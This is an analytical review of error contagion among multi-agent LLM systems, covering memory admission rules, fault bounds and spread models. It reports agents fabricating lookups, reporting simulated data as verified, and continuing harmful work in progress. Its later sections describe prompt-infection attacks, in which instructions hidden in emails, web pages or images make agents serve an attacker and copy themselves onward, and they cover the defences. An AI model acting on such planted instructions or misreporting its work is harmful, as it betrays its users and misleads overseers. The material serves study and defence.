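Many systems decide whether to store a claim by counting how many sources support it. This fails if one source copied another, as with the four agents that all had o3's list in their notes. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different rules handle copied claims.

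In each run, six agents work for six rounds with a shared memory. They read the sources given to them, retrieve what is in the memory and propose new claims. A rule then determines which claims are stored. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the memory. All the content is fictional, so no model can know the answer from its training. The researchers wrote the sources themselves, so they know which ones are copies. They ran the experiment with three small open-weight models and with Claude Opus 5.

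In one set of runs, an agent received a false source and a copy of it in the same round. The table shows the percentage of times the agent then gave the false answer.

| Rule for storing a claim | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as official |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store everything | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Majority of cited sources | 88 | 85 | 78 |
| Two sources, after merging near-identical texts | 0 | 68 | 75 |
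| Official source required | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Two sources, with all copying known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging near-identical texts stops an exact copy from counting as a second source, but a paraphrase usually still counts. This is a serious weakness because language models reword text all the time. Requiring an official source worked until the researchers labelled the copy as an official document. The rule in the last row used information that no real system would have, and the researchers tested it with only two of the four models.

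Even that rule can't distinguish true claims from false ones. When the second source was an independent restatement, the rule stored false claims in 95% of runs and true ones in 90%.

Rules that reject copies also reject a lot of true information. Across all runs, the rules that required independent sources let agents store 12% to 31% of the false claims they proposed, but only 5% to 13% of the true ones. An exact copy adds no independent evidence, whether its source is true or false, so these rules rejected copies of both.

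#### What the reader does with a false claim

When the memory held a false claim with no true claim beside it, the reader repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model (97% for Claude Opus 5). When nothing was stored, the reader always declined to answer. These results show that once a false claim is stored, the reader will repeat it without further support. They don't show that the reader ignored warning signs, because it had no other source.

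A competing true claim helped a great deal. With one false and one true claim in the memory, the reader gave only the false answer in 15% of cases. Including cases where the reader gave both answers, the false claim appeared in 60% of answers with Qwen3.5-9B and 16% with Claude Opus 5. The protection weakened as false claims accumulated. With three or more false claims and one true claim, the reader gave only the false answer in 42% of cases. All these results come from one kind of scenario, in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

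Li and colleagues also tested whether agents make the problem worse by reading the memory and writing its contents back in new words. They let the memory store everything and stopped the agents from reading it. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims the agents proposed fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, so about three quarters of those claims had depended on reading the memory first. But the number of false claims stored hardly changed, from 28 to 27 over 60 runs. The errors had come from the sources, and the agents mostly added repetition. The repetition could still cause harm under a rule that counts supporting sources, but the researchers did not test this.

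### Evidence that nobody used

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six existing multi-agent systems, rather than planting false figures as Singh and Pawar did or writing false sources as Li and colleagues did. Most of the runs involved questions that required research. The researchers used Claude to read each run's full log and identify the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

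The errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and took another 67% of the run to show. An error passed through a median of five hops (range two to eight) before the visible failure. A hop is a point at which something reuses the error, so five hops need not involve five agents. Usually, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent in a message, and one of the two acted on it.

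About a quarter of the errors were fabrications, such as a lookup that an agent reported but never made. Wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information were more common, at 42%. In ten runs the error was in the first handoff, where a manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different one. The team never saw the real question, so it could not have reached the right answer even if all its members had agreed.

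In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs and left it unused in 88% of them. In 41 runs, the agent that received the evidence never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

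That percentage doesn't measure how often agents overlook evidence in general, because the sample included only failed runs, and a run will often succeed if an agent notices a contradiction and fixes the error. Contradictions are also easier to see for an annotator who knows that the run failed. No human checked Claude's annotations, but Wang and colleagues compared 88 of them with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. The annotation and the label were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. They don't have to match, since an error can enter a plan well before an agent acts on it. In about 16 runs, the final answer came from the software around the agents after a crash, not directly from an agent.

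An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 the agents responded in some way, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed what the agents did next but still relied on the false belief behind the old one, so they ran into the same problem in a different form.

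## Does contagion without an attacker break a fixed fault bound?

The theorem behind the fault bound still holds under contagion, but contagion can violate its main assumption, which is that at most f participants in a run are faulty. Whether an agent that adopts a peer's mistake counts as faulty depends on the definition of a fault, and researchers use two definitions that give different answers.

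### The argument, premise by premise

Imagine that seven agents debate the tank question, and ordinary software then runs a Byzantine agreement algorithm on their final answers. On the classical definition of a fault, the argument goes like this:

1. If n ≥ 3f + 1 and at most f participants are faulty, the algorithm brings all the others to agreement.
2. A participant is faulty if it departs from the rules.
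3. An agent that reads a peer's answer, finds it convincing and repeats it has followed the rules.
4. Contagion therefore adds no faulty participants, and the guarantee holds.

The conclusion is correct, but the guarantee is less useful than it seems. If five agents start with 12 minutes and two with 16, and the debate brings all seven to 16, the number of faults is still zero. The algorithm then produces agreement as guaranteed, but on the wrong answer. When all loyal participants put in the same value, an agreement algorithm must return that value. Without this requirement, it could reach agreement by ignoring its inputs and always returning the same value.

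The second definition counts a wrong answer as a fault. Lee and colleagues use it when they class agents that follow the protocol but answer wrongly as Byzantine. This changes the second premise. An agent now becomes faulty when a peer misleads it, so the number of faults depends on the messages. A limit on how many agents are wrong at the start no longer limits how many are wrong later. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover runs in which more than f agents are wrong.

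Lee and colleagues' definition can in principle cover agents misled by their peers. It counts an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in some round, even if it only began doing so after a peer misled it in round three. But the designer has to choose the fault bound before the run, and nobody knows which agents are Byzantine until the run is over.

In their experiments, Lee and colleagues sorted the agents by model instead. Each group had four strong agents counted as reliable, two weak agents counted as faulty, and one adversarial agent. On 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents in a fully connected group were right 85% of the time before they communicated. After six rounds, they were right 17% of the time under an earlier protocol, which relies on the agents' self-reported confidence, and 82% of the time under Lee and colleagues' own protocol. The adversarial agent,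 which always reported full confidence, contributed to the drop under the earlier protocol, so this isn't a case of benign contagion. Still, the agents classified as reliable ended up wrong on most of the questions. Even before communicating, they were wrong on 15% of these questions and about a fifth of the mathematics problems, so we can't tell from a model's general ability whether it is wrong on a particular question.

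Classical proofs avoid this difficulty because the algorithm also fixes how a loyal participant responds to messages. A lieutenant takes the majority of the three values he has received, so a single false report provably won't change the result. In a debate, the response is whatever the language model writes after reading its peers' messages.

A limit on the initial errors can therefore be enough, provided a rule keeps correct agents from becoming wrong. We have no such proof for a model that reads an argument and decides whether to believe it. The designer could instead assume that at most f agents are wrong at any point in the run, but that assumes errors won't spread, which is what the protocol was supposed to ensure.

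### Seven agents with room for two faults

Seven agents is the smallest group in which n ≥ 3f + 1 allows two faults. If each agent is wrong on 15% of questions and they err independently, the chance that more than two are wrong at the start is

1 − (0.85⁷ + 7 × 0.15 × 0.85⁶ + 21 × 0.15² × 0.85⁵) = 0.074.

So in 7.4% of runs, the group exceeds the limit before anyone has sent a message.

Xie and colleagues have a simple model of what happens once the agents communicate. In each round, every wrong peer that a right agent reads has a probability β of passing on the error. An agent that already holds the error drops it with probability δ. If s_i(t) is again the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, then

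s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π (1 − β · s_j(t))],

where the product runs over the peers j that agent i reads. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one wrong peer succeeds, assuming that each peer's attempt is independent of the others.

Suppose exactly two of the seven agents are wrong, every agent reads all the others, and β and δ are both 0.1. A right agent avoids picking up the error from either wrong peer with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so it adopts the error with probability 0.19. On average, 0.95 of the five right agents become wrong. Each wrong agent stays wrong with probability 0.9, so an average of 1.8 remain wrong. The expected number of wrong agents therefore rises from 2 to 2.75 in one round. The table compares this group with one in which errors spread less easily and agents recover more often.

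| | β = 0.1, δ = 0.1 | β = 0.02, δ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong agents that stay wrong | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| Right agents that become wrong | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Expected number wrong after one round | 2.75 | 1.80 |
| Chance that more than two are wrong | 57% | 12% |

The last row matters more for a fault bound than the average does. In the second group, errors tend to die out, but about one run in eight still exceeds the limit after a single round.

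In the model, errors multiply while they are rare if β · ρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue) of the matrix that records which agents read which others. When all n agents read one another, ρ(A) = n − 1. β · ρ(A) is 0.6 in the first group, well above δ, and 0.12 in the second, below δ.

Adding agents to tolerate more faults can therefore cause errors to grow. Thirteen agents satisfy n ≥ 3f + 1 with four faults instead of two. But each agent now reads twelve peers, so with the second group's values β · ρ(A) rises to 0.24, which is above 0.2, and errors begin to grow. In practice, β may fall when agents read more peers, because each message then has less weight. The values that Xie and colleagues fitted to real agents are consistent with this explanation, with a β of 0.92 in a chain, where each agent reads one other, and 0.37 in a group of five that all read one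 another.

#### How far to trust the model

The model leaves out the spread of correct answers. A wrong agent recovers with the same probability δ whether its peers are all right or all wrong. With both values at 0.1, the equations therefore lead to about 5.6 wrong agents out of seven in the long run, even if only one starts out wrong. Real debates don't usually go that way. In the debates of Batra and colleagues, split groups that reached agreement mostly settled on the initial majority's answer. The single-round figures are more reliable than the long-run prediction.

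The growth condition also fails for one-way chains. If each agent passes its work to the next and no agent reports back, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition predicts no growth for any β. Yet in Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain, the message they tracked reached 92% of the agents on average. The condition describes errors that circulate, but an error can reach every agent in a chain by passing through once. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic, not a guarantee for deployed systems.

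They also fitted β and δ to the spread of a random, meaningless codeword rather than false claims. They gave the codeword to one agent and counted how many agents repeated it exactly over five rounds, with 20 runs for each network. This cleanly tests who passes text to whom, but an agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, so the fitted values are weak evidence of how easily an error spreads. In the debates of Becker and colleagues, uninformed agents adopted a misinformed peer's answer in 0% to 62% of cases, depending on the speaking order, so both columns of the table are plausible.

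How easily a false claim spreads also depends on where it appears. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's system instructions. In five of six multi-agent frameworks, every agent adopted it, and in the sixth, 89% of agents did. When they inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final product in at most 12% of runs for 17 of 18 combinations of framework and task. The two experiments measured different outcomes, but the gap is large enough to matter. An agent's own mistake is more like the ordinary message than the system instruction.

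How far an error spreads also depends on which agent receives it. In two frameworks built around a coordinator, a notice given to the coordinator infected the whole group, while the same notice given to a worker led to infection rates of only 10% and 16%. Under a fault bound, either case counts as a single fault.

### Faults that convert their neighbours

Researchers in distributed computing studied contagious faults long before language-model agents existed. *Democratic Consensus and the Local Majority Rule* (Mustafa and Pekeč, 2000) describes a network whose processors are all meant to store the same value, but some copies contain an error, which may be as innocent as a rounding mistake. To repair the copies, each processor repeatedly adopts the value held by most of its neighbours.

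This rule can also spread the damage. Flocchini (2008), in *Contamination and Decontamination in Majority-Based Systems*, explains that when most of a sound processor's neighbours are faulty, it takes on their corrupted data, and nobody can distinguish it from the processors that were faulty from the start. Bermond and Peleg, in *The Power of Small Coalitions in Graphs*, asked how many processors a small coalition could control by forming a majority of each processor's neighbours.

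Whether contagion without an attacker breaks a fixed fault bound depends heavily on the network and on how agents handle ties. In one example, nine agents form a ring and each reads only its two neighbours. One agent is wrong and stays wrong, and a right agent adopts the error if at least half of its neighbours hold it. Three agents are wrong after one round, then five, then seven, and all nine after four rounds. If wrong agents also follow this rule, they switch back and forth for a while, but all nine are wrong after eight rounds. If every agent keeps its own answer in a tie, the single error is gone after one round, because both of the wrong agent's neighbours are right.

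With seven agents that all read one another, two errors don't spread, since each right agent sees only two wrong answers among six. Three errors are enough to convert the whole group in one round if ties go to the error. If agents keep their own answer in a tie, the four right agents don't change, while the three wrong ones each see four right answers out of six and correct themselves. Mustafa and Pekeč prove that a fully connected network with an odd number of members always restores the initial majority under this second rule. (That two errors are harmless here and f is also 2 is a coincidence. Among 13 agents, f is 4, but a takeover needs six errors.)

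Flocchini also reports that taking over n members within t rounds requires at least n / (2t + 1) initial errors when every member has the same number of neighbours, ties go to the error and errors are permanent. For the ring of nine, the minimum is three errors for a takeover within one round, two within two rounds and one within four. A bound for such a system therefore has to include the number of rounds as well as the number of initial errors.

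In some networks, no fixed fraction of initial errors is small enough to be safe. Berger's *Dynamic Monopolies of Constant Size* (2001) constructs networks in which 18 members can convert all the others by majority rule, however large the network is. In one network of 27,019 members, those 18, fewer than one in a thousand, convert the rest in 20 rounds. This happens even though ties don't favour the error and the original 18 can be converted back. With 36 initial members, the result holds for any rule about ties. By comparison, the bound n ≥ 3f + 1 requires only 55 participants to tolerate 18 faults.

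Berger's networks are designed for this purpose, and nobody would build one by accident. But Mustafa and Pekeč found that a network has to be very well connected before the majority rule is safe for every starting pattern. For instance, each member and everyone within two steps of it must together make up more than half of the network. They conclude that a purely local rule can't reliably find a global majority.

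Language-model agents don't follow a strict majority rule, since they also respond to arguments and to their own earlier answers, but some come close. In the test by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how many of its peers had the right answer. For such agents, who reads whom could matter as much as how many are wrong. Most debate experiments let every agent read all the others, which is the safest arrangement under a majority rule, so their results may not carry over to agents that each read only a few others.

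### Can a model's error count as a crash?

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model systems don't need 3f + 1 agents. It treats a model's errors as crash faults because the errors aren't malicious, and for crash faults 2f + 1 participants are enough.

A participant with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. A model that makes an honest mistake still sends a false message, so its mistake isn't a crash fault. If three of five participants crash, the other two can't form a majority and the group has to wait, but everything it has received is correct. If three of five models give the same wrong answer, the group returns that answer by majority vote.

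The number 2f + 1 is still right for their system, but for a different reason. Several models work on the same small task in parallel without reading one another's answers, and a single program collects and counts the results. No model can send different answers to different peers, so the system doesn't have the problem that makes 3f + 1 necessary. It needs only a simple majority vote, in which 2f + 1 voters can tolerate f wrong answers.

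Because the models don't communicate, an error can't spread among them while they work on a task, but it can still spread from one task to the next. The system passes each winning answer on as a verified fact, although the vote shows only that it had the most support. If that answer is wrong, every later task that depends on it starts from the same error, much as with the false Boeing figure.

The reliability that Patel and colleagues report depends on the models making different mistakes. With 13 models that are each wrong 5% of the time, independent errors would produce a wrong majority about once in a million tasks, and the paper reports 3.4 errors per million. For correlated errors, it proves that the error rate is at most

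(1 − ρ) · P + ρ · p,

where p is the error rate of one model, P is the error rate of the vote with independent errors and ρ is the correlation. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families. With that value, their own theorem allows an error rate of up to 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The true rate may be lower, since this is an upper limit, but the theorem can't support a claim of 3.4.

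Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This comes from a mistake in the algebra. If we set the expression above equal to the target rate T and solve for ρ, we get

ρ = (T − P) / (p − P),

but the paper has p − T in the numerator. With the correct formula and 13 models, the tolerable correlation is about 0.00005. With the 11 models in the paper's example, no correlation is tolerable, because even independent errors would exceed 3.4 per million.

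Patel and colleagues also assume that when models err, they rarely choose the same wrong answer. Under this assumption, two models that both err on a question with three wrong options would agree at most a third of the time, but the models that Kim and colleagues compared agreed almost twice as often. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share.

### Do changing fault numbers make the theory useless?

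Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, takes nearly the opposite view, concluding that the classical guarantees are "inapplicable" to networks of language-model agents. According to the survey, classical theory assumes deterministic participants and a fixed, known number of Byzantine ones, but language models give variable answers, and the number of compromised agents can grow as an infection spreads.

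The objection about numbers is partly right. The theorem requires an upper limit on the number of faults that holds for the whole run, but the exact number can be unknown and can change within that limit. If a designer chooses ten agents to tolerate three faults, one agent can be faulty at the start and two more can become faulty later without affecting the guarantee. The limit can also be higher than the actual number of faults. Anand and Pappas used a filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals before each agent chooses a number. They set it for six Byzantine agents when there were actually none, two or four, and the agents reached agreement in all ten trials of each setting.

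Going over the limit doesn't make failure certain, either. Under the theorem, it means only that some behaviour by that many faulty participants could prevent agreement. In the same experiments, the filter kept working with more Byzantine agents than the theorem allows, because these agents proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. Honest mistakes usually won't follow the worst possible pattern, but they may not be extreme enough for a filter to remove.

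As for variable answers, the theorem lets faulty participants behave in any way, including randomly, and requires only the others to carry out the algorithm. If ordinary software relays and counts the answers, a language model only supplies one of the inputs, so its randomness can't prevent agreement. Chu's objection is much stronger when the models themselves decide how to respond to messages. In Anand and Pappas's unfiltered trials, such agents sometimes failed to agree even with no Byzantine agent present.

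The guarantee applies to every run that stays within the limit, if the loyal participants follow the algorithm, so "inapplicable" is too strong. Chu is right that an infection can push a run over a limit chosen in advance, and under Lee and colleagues' definition an honest error can too.

### What restores a bound

The simplest remedy is to have each agent commit to an answer before the agents communicate, and to count only these first answers in the vote. Later messages then can't change how many of the counted answers are wrong.

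The designer can then set separate limits for agents that break the rules and for wrong answers. Seven agents that exchange their answers directly can agree on what everyone answered if at most two break the rules. The majority answer is right if at most three answers are wrong, including any from rule-breakers. For example, one rule-breaker and two honest mistakes would be within both limits. If no agent breaks the rules and each errs independently 15% of the time, more than three of the seven are wrong in only 1.2% of runs. However, the group gives up any corrections that discussion might have brought.

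If the agents do need to talk, the bound has to cover the whole run, which means limiting how far an error can travel. In the ring of nine, an error can reach at most one more agent on each side per round. If errors spread only by contact, one initial error, however persuasive, leads to at most three wrong agents after one round, so a vote then is still correct. After two rounds, five agents could be wrong and the vote could fail. In a fully connected debate, an error can reach every agent in one round, so this worst-case limit is useless there. The theory of mobile adversaries also deals with faults that move during a run, but in that theory an attacker moves them.

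The third remedy is to accept that any limit will sometimes fail and estimate how often. In 1992, David Powell introduced the term "assumption coverage" for the probability that an assumption holds in the real system. For a guarantee that depends on an assumption X,

P(guarantee) = P(guarantee given X) × P(X) + ε,

where ε covers the runs that turn out well even though X is false. A proof can raise the first factor to 1, but it does nothing for P(X).

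For the seven agents, let X be the assumption that at most two are wrong. Without communication, its coverage is 92.6%. (A majority vote does better because it is also right when exactly three agents are wrong, and those runs belong to ε.) If the agents then read one another once, with β and δ both at 0.1, the chance that at most two are wrong both before and after the exchange falls to 76.5%. With β at 0.02 and δ at 0.2, it is 89.9%. The proof is the same in all three cases, but the share of runs its guarantee covers changes.

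Common causes also lower the coverage, even if the agents never communicate. Suppose each agent is wrong with probability 0.6 on a tenth of the questions and 0.1 on the others. Each agent is still wrong 15% of the time overall, but more than two agents are now wrong in 11.3% of runs instead of 7.4%. More than three, a majority, are wrong in 7.3% of runs instead of 1.2%, about six times as often. The correlation between two agents' errors in this example is about 0.18, less than half the average that Kohli found among nine real models.

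Two groups with the same number of effective independent voters can differ greatly in how often several agents fail together. Replacing n with that number in n ≥ 3f + 1 therefore doesn't account for such correlations.

A more direct test is to run the whole system on questions with known answers and count the runs in which more than f agents are wrong at any point. This covers both common causes and contagion, and the designer doesn't have to estimate β, δ or ρ. If the limit holds in all 300 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of runs on questions of the same kind. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Any change to the models, the prompts or the number of rounds would require a new test.

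## How does it differ from deliberate prompt infection?

A prompt infection and an accidental error can both spread from one agent to a whole group, but agents pass them on for different reasons, so different measures stop them. A designer can learn how often a group goes wrong by accident by testing it on questions with known answers. Such a test reveals little about how the group would handle an attacker, who won't choose a typical question or wait for a typical mistake.

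### Prompt infection since 2024

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack that spreads between agents much as a computer virus spreads between machines. The attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An agent that follows the instruction works for the attacker instead of its user and passes the instruction on to other agents.

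The researchers tested the attack on chains of agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When agents could read only part of the earlier conversation, an attack that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying one could get further. The researchers also simulated towns of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. The infection started with one agent and reached all 10 agents in a small town in about 5 turns and all 50 in a larger one in about 11.

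Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, used a manipulated image instead of text and simulated up to a million agents. They put the image into one agent's memory, and after 27 to 31 rounds of conversation in random pairs, nearly all the agents carried it and behaved harmfully. In each round, half the agents ask a question and the other half answer, and only the agent that asks can pass the image on. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects the agent it questions, and γ the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. Then

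dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers approaches 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the infection dies out. Group size has little effect on how fast the infection spreads. With β = 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. All the agents ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest.

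Later work suggests that such attacks are possible outside simulations, but designers can make them much harder. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested five language models and concluded that current agent ecosystems already have the architecture a self-replicating attack needs, though busy channels and stricter settings would slow it down. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system and found that four changes to its architecture lowered the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

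### Point by point

| | Error without an attacker | Prompt infection | Basis for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | An agent's mistake, or a false source it read in good faith | Someone plants it on purpose | Definition |
| What agents pass on | A claim, often in new words | An instruction to copy | Definition |
| Why the receiver accepts it | It seems true, or others agree | The agent mistakes it for a legitimate instruction | Mostly reasoned |
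| Does competence protect? | Knowing the subject helps | Recognising the attack helps | Measured in separate experiments |
| Does it outlive the question? | Only if agents store it or build on it | Yes, while it stays in context or memory | Partly measured |
| Detection | Requires the right answer or a reliable source | The instruction itself can look suspicious | Measured on documents, not agent groups |
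| Cure | Correct the claim and whatever rests on it | Remove the text and restore the infected agents | Mostly reasoned |

None of the experiments discussed here compared an honest mistake with a self-copying instruction in the same group of agents. The differences that the table lists as measured come from comparing figures across different agents and tasks.

An agent that adopts a peer's claim usually treats it as evidence or follows the majority, whereas an infected agent obeys text it was only supposed to read. Lee and Tiwari therefore tried marking each agent's messages so that the next agent could distinguish them from the user's instructions. Marking alone didn't stop the infection, but it worked well when combined with other safeguards. Marking would probably do little against an honest mistake, because agents in a debate already know the answers come from other agents and adopt them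 anyway.

Catching an error and resisting an infection take different skills, and an agent can easily be good at one and bad at the other. To catch the mistake in the tank example, an agent has to do the sum, whereas to resist an infection it only has to recognize that it shouldn't take orders from an email, whatever the email is about.

Lee and Tiwari report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 ignored 9%. These are probably shares of the failed attacks, since more attacks succeeded against GPT-4o overall. GPT-3.5 often garbled the instruction or did nothing with it. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was better at recognising the attack but also better at carrying it out once infected. The same may be true of accidental errors, because a stronger model can write a more convincing argument for a wrong answer. Both models are now old, so these percentages may not apply to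 current ones.

**Persistence.** Once agents move on from the tank to a question about trains, the answer "16 minutes" is harmless unless an agent has stored it. A prompt infection doesn't depend on the question, so it can follow an agent from task to task, but it also needs memory to survive. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero unless the attack also made the agents' memory systems rank the text as important. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, an agent recovered when newer images pushed the manipulated one out of its memory, so agents with longer memories recovered more slowly. The made-up contact list in the AI Village shows that an accidental error can also last for days in memory.

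*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested a detector on documents that a language model had retrieved to answer a question. The detector caught all the documents with planted instructions, 53% of those with contradictions, 20% of those with subtle changes and none of those with one name swapped for another. These percentages are rough, since the reported error margins imply only about 15 altered cases of each type. The researchers made all these changes deliberately, so the test shows that instructions are easier to detect than false claims, whoever wrote them. An attacker who swaps a name would be as hard to detect as an agent that confuses two people.

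Agents in the group can't determine a false claim's origin from the message either. Lee and colleagues assume that the other agents can't tell honest but mistaken agents from malicious ones. The speed of spread doesn't reliably indicate an attack, because the equation for the manipulated image and Xie and colleagues' model of false claims both combine a chance of passing something on with a chance of recovery.

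Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, found that removing the attackers isn't enough to stop the harm, because the honest agents they have misled keep spreading it. After three rounds, attacks through tools were 30% more successful, and attacks through memory 11% more successful, when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with the misled agents. Their defence replaces the attackers with copies of a benign agent and has a language model remove the harmful content from the misled agents' replies. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the success rate from 67.5% to 2.1% for attacks through tools and from 38.3% to 6.1% for attacks through memory.

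Correcting the misled agents could also help after an honest mistake, but the rest of this defence assumes an attacker. If an agent seems misled but has no suspicious neighbour, the detector is more likely to treat the case as a false alarm. This makes sense when every error starts with an attacker, but an agent that misreads a question by itself has no suspicious neighbour, and several agents whose errors share a cause may have none either.

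Replacing an agent that made an honest mistake may not help, because a fresh copy of the same model can make the same mistake. Using different models is also likely to help more against an infection than against honest mistakes. Chu notes that an attack designed for one model family may not work on another, whereas Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share many of their errors.

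### What an attacker changes about a guarantee

An attacker can choose where and when the first error occurs, so a guarantee against attacks has to cover the worst case. When errors are accidental, a designer can try to estimate how often they occur.

In groups with a coordinator, an attacker who can choose where an error starts can spread it much further than an accidental mistake spreads on average. Suppose a group has one coordinator and four workers, each equally likely to make the first mistake. In one framework, Xie and colleagues found that errors spread to 100% of the group from the coordinator and about 10% from a worker. At those rates, an accidental mistake would reach an average of about 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10% = 28% of the group, while an attacker who can reach the coordinator would infect the whole group every time.

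An attacker can also choose when to speak. In the debates of Becker and colleagues, a misinformed agent was far more persuasive when it spoke last. If three agents speak in random order, one that is honestly mistaken will speak last a third of the time, but an attacker can aim for that position in every debate.

Even 300 test runs without a failure give no assurance against an attacker, who needs to find only one kind of run that fails and can then repeat it.

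But errors can also coincide without an attacker. If seven copies of a model retrieve the same outdated document, they can all be wrong at the same moment, so a probabilistic bound has to account for joint errors. An attacker who finds a question that every copy of a model gets wrong can also exploit that shared error to defeat a majority vote without infecting any agent.

### The mobile adversary

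In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) modeled faults that move through a network. Their adversary keeps infecting new machines, but they assumed that detection keeps pace, so at most a fixed fraction of the machines is infected in any one round, although every machine may be infected at some point. They showed that a network with enough redundancy can still compute correctly under these conditions.

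Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, worked out how many machines this takes for a family of algorithms in which machines repeatedly discard some of the numbers they receive and average others, until they nearly agree. These algorithms need

n > 3a + 2s + b,

where a is the number of machines that may send different false values to different peers, s is the number that send the same false value to everyone, and b is the number with an obvious fault, such as silence.

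Suppose the adversary controls f machines in each round. When it moves on, it leaves up to f "cured" machines whose data may still be wrong. What they do next determines how many machines the network needs:

- If cured machines know what happened, they can stay silent for a round, so a = f and b = f, which gives n > 4f.
- If they don't know, they may send the same wrong value to everyone, so a = f and s = f, which gives n > 5f.
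- If the adversary has also left false messages waiting to go out, cured machines behave like infected ones for another round, so a = 2f and n > 6f.

With two faults at a time, the network needs at least 9, 11 or 13 machines respectively, compared with 7 when the faults stay where they are.

The mobile-adversary model fits accidental contagion poorly, although an agent that has adopted an honest mistake does resemble a cured machine that can't detect that its data is wrong. The adversary can hold only f machines at once, so at that limit it must release one before taking another. An error stays with agent B when agent A adopts it, so the number of wrong agents can grow. In the seven-agent example above, the expected number rose from 2 to 2.75 in a single round.

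Prompt infections also copy themselves, so they fit the model only if something cleans agents quickly enough. In Gu and colleagues' equation, an infection rate of β = 0.5 and a recovery rate of γ = 0.2 would leave about 20% of agents infected in the long run. The average number of infected agents could then stay within a limit, even though the infection never disappears.

Honest mistakes are harder to recover from than deliberate infection. Bonomi and colleagues assume that every machine keeps a correct copy of its program in memory that the adversary can't change. An agent that makes an honest mistake has an undamaged program, and the group has no stored copy of the right answer to restore.

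The model also can't represent a common cause that makes more than f agents wrong in the first round, before any error has spread. Yet it assumes that faults are as harmful as possible, which honest mistakes rarely are. A designer who relied on it would need extra agents to resist malicious faults, but would still have no protection when all seven agents misread the question.

### Mistakes an attacker could have planted

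A false claim can look the same whether it comes from an honest agent or an attacker, so Xie and colleagues use one mathematical model for both cases. An attacker can choose which agent receives the claim and word it so that agents are more likely to adopt it and less likely to drop it, but the same equations apply from then on.

In tests by Xie and colleagues, the wording of an inserted false claim greatly affected how often it reached the final product. In general-knowledge tasks in the LangChain framework, a plain false claim did so in 3.3% of runs. The rate was 95% with a false appeal to authority and 100% with a false security warning. Across all tasks, these two kinds of wording succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

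This comparison is fair because all the claims entered as ordinary messages, unlike the outdated notice that the researchers put in an agent's system instructions.

The large effect of wording suggests that most honest mistakes spread much less easily than a well-designed attack. However, honest agents can also make a false claim sound official when they rewrite it, as the agents in the AI Village did with the rejection from Heifer International.

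### Harmful strategies without an attacker

Agents can also copy a forbidden way of completing a task. This behavior can start without an attacker and spread between agents, but it isn't an honest mistake if they know it breaks the rules.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, distinguishes inventing a harmful strategy from continuing one that another agent has started. The study tested this on 20 office and technical tasks. Each agent received a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, or the history of an agent that was about to carry out the same harmful request, with the word "Continue" added at the end. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent then took the harmful action.

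| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Harmful work in progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

All four models acted harmfully more often when they took over work in progress than when they received the request directly, though for Qwen the difference was a single task. Having an action ready to carry out seems to have mattered most. When the researchers cut off the history partway, GLM-5.3-Flash acted harmfully in 6 of the 22 cases where the cut came at a complete action and in none of the 38 where it came in the middle of text.

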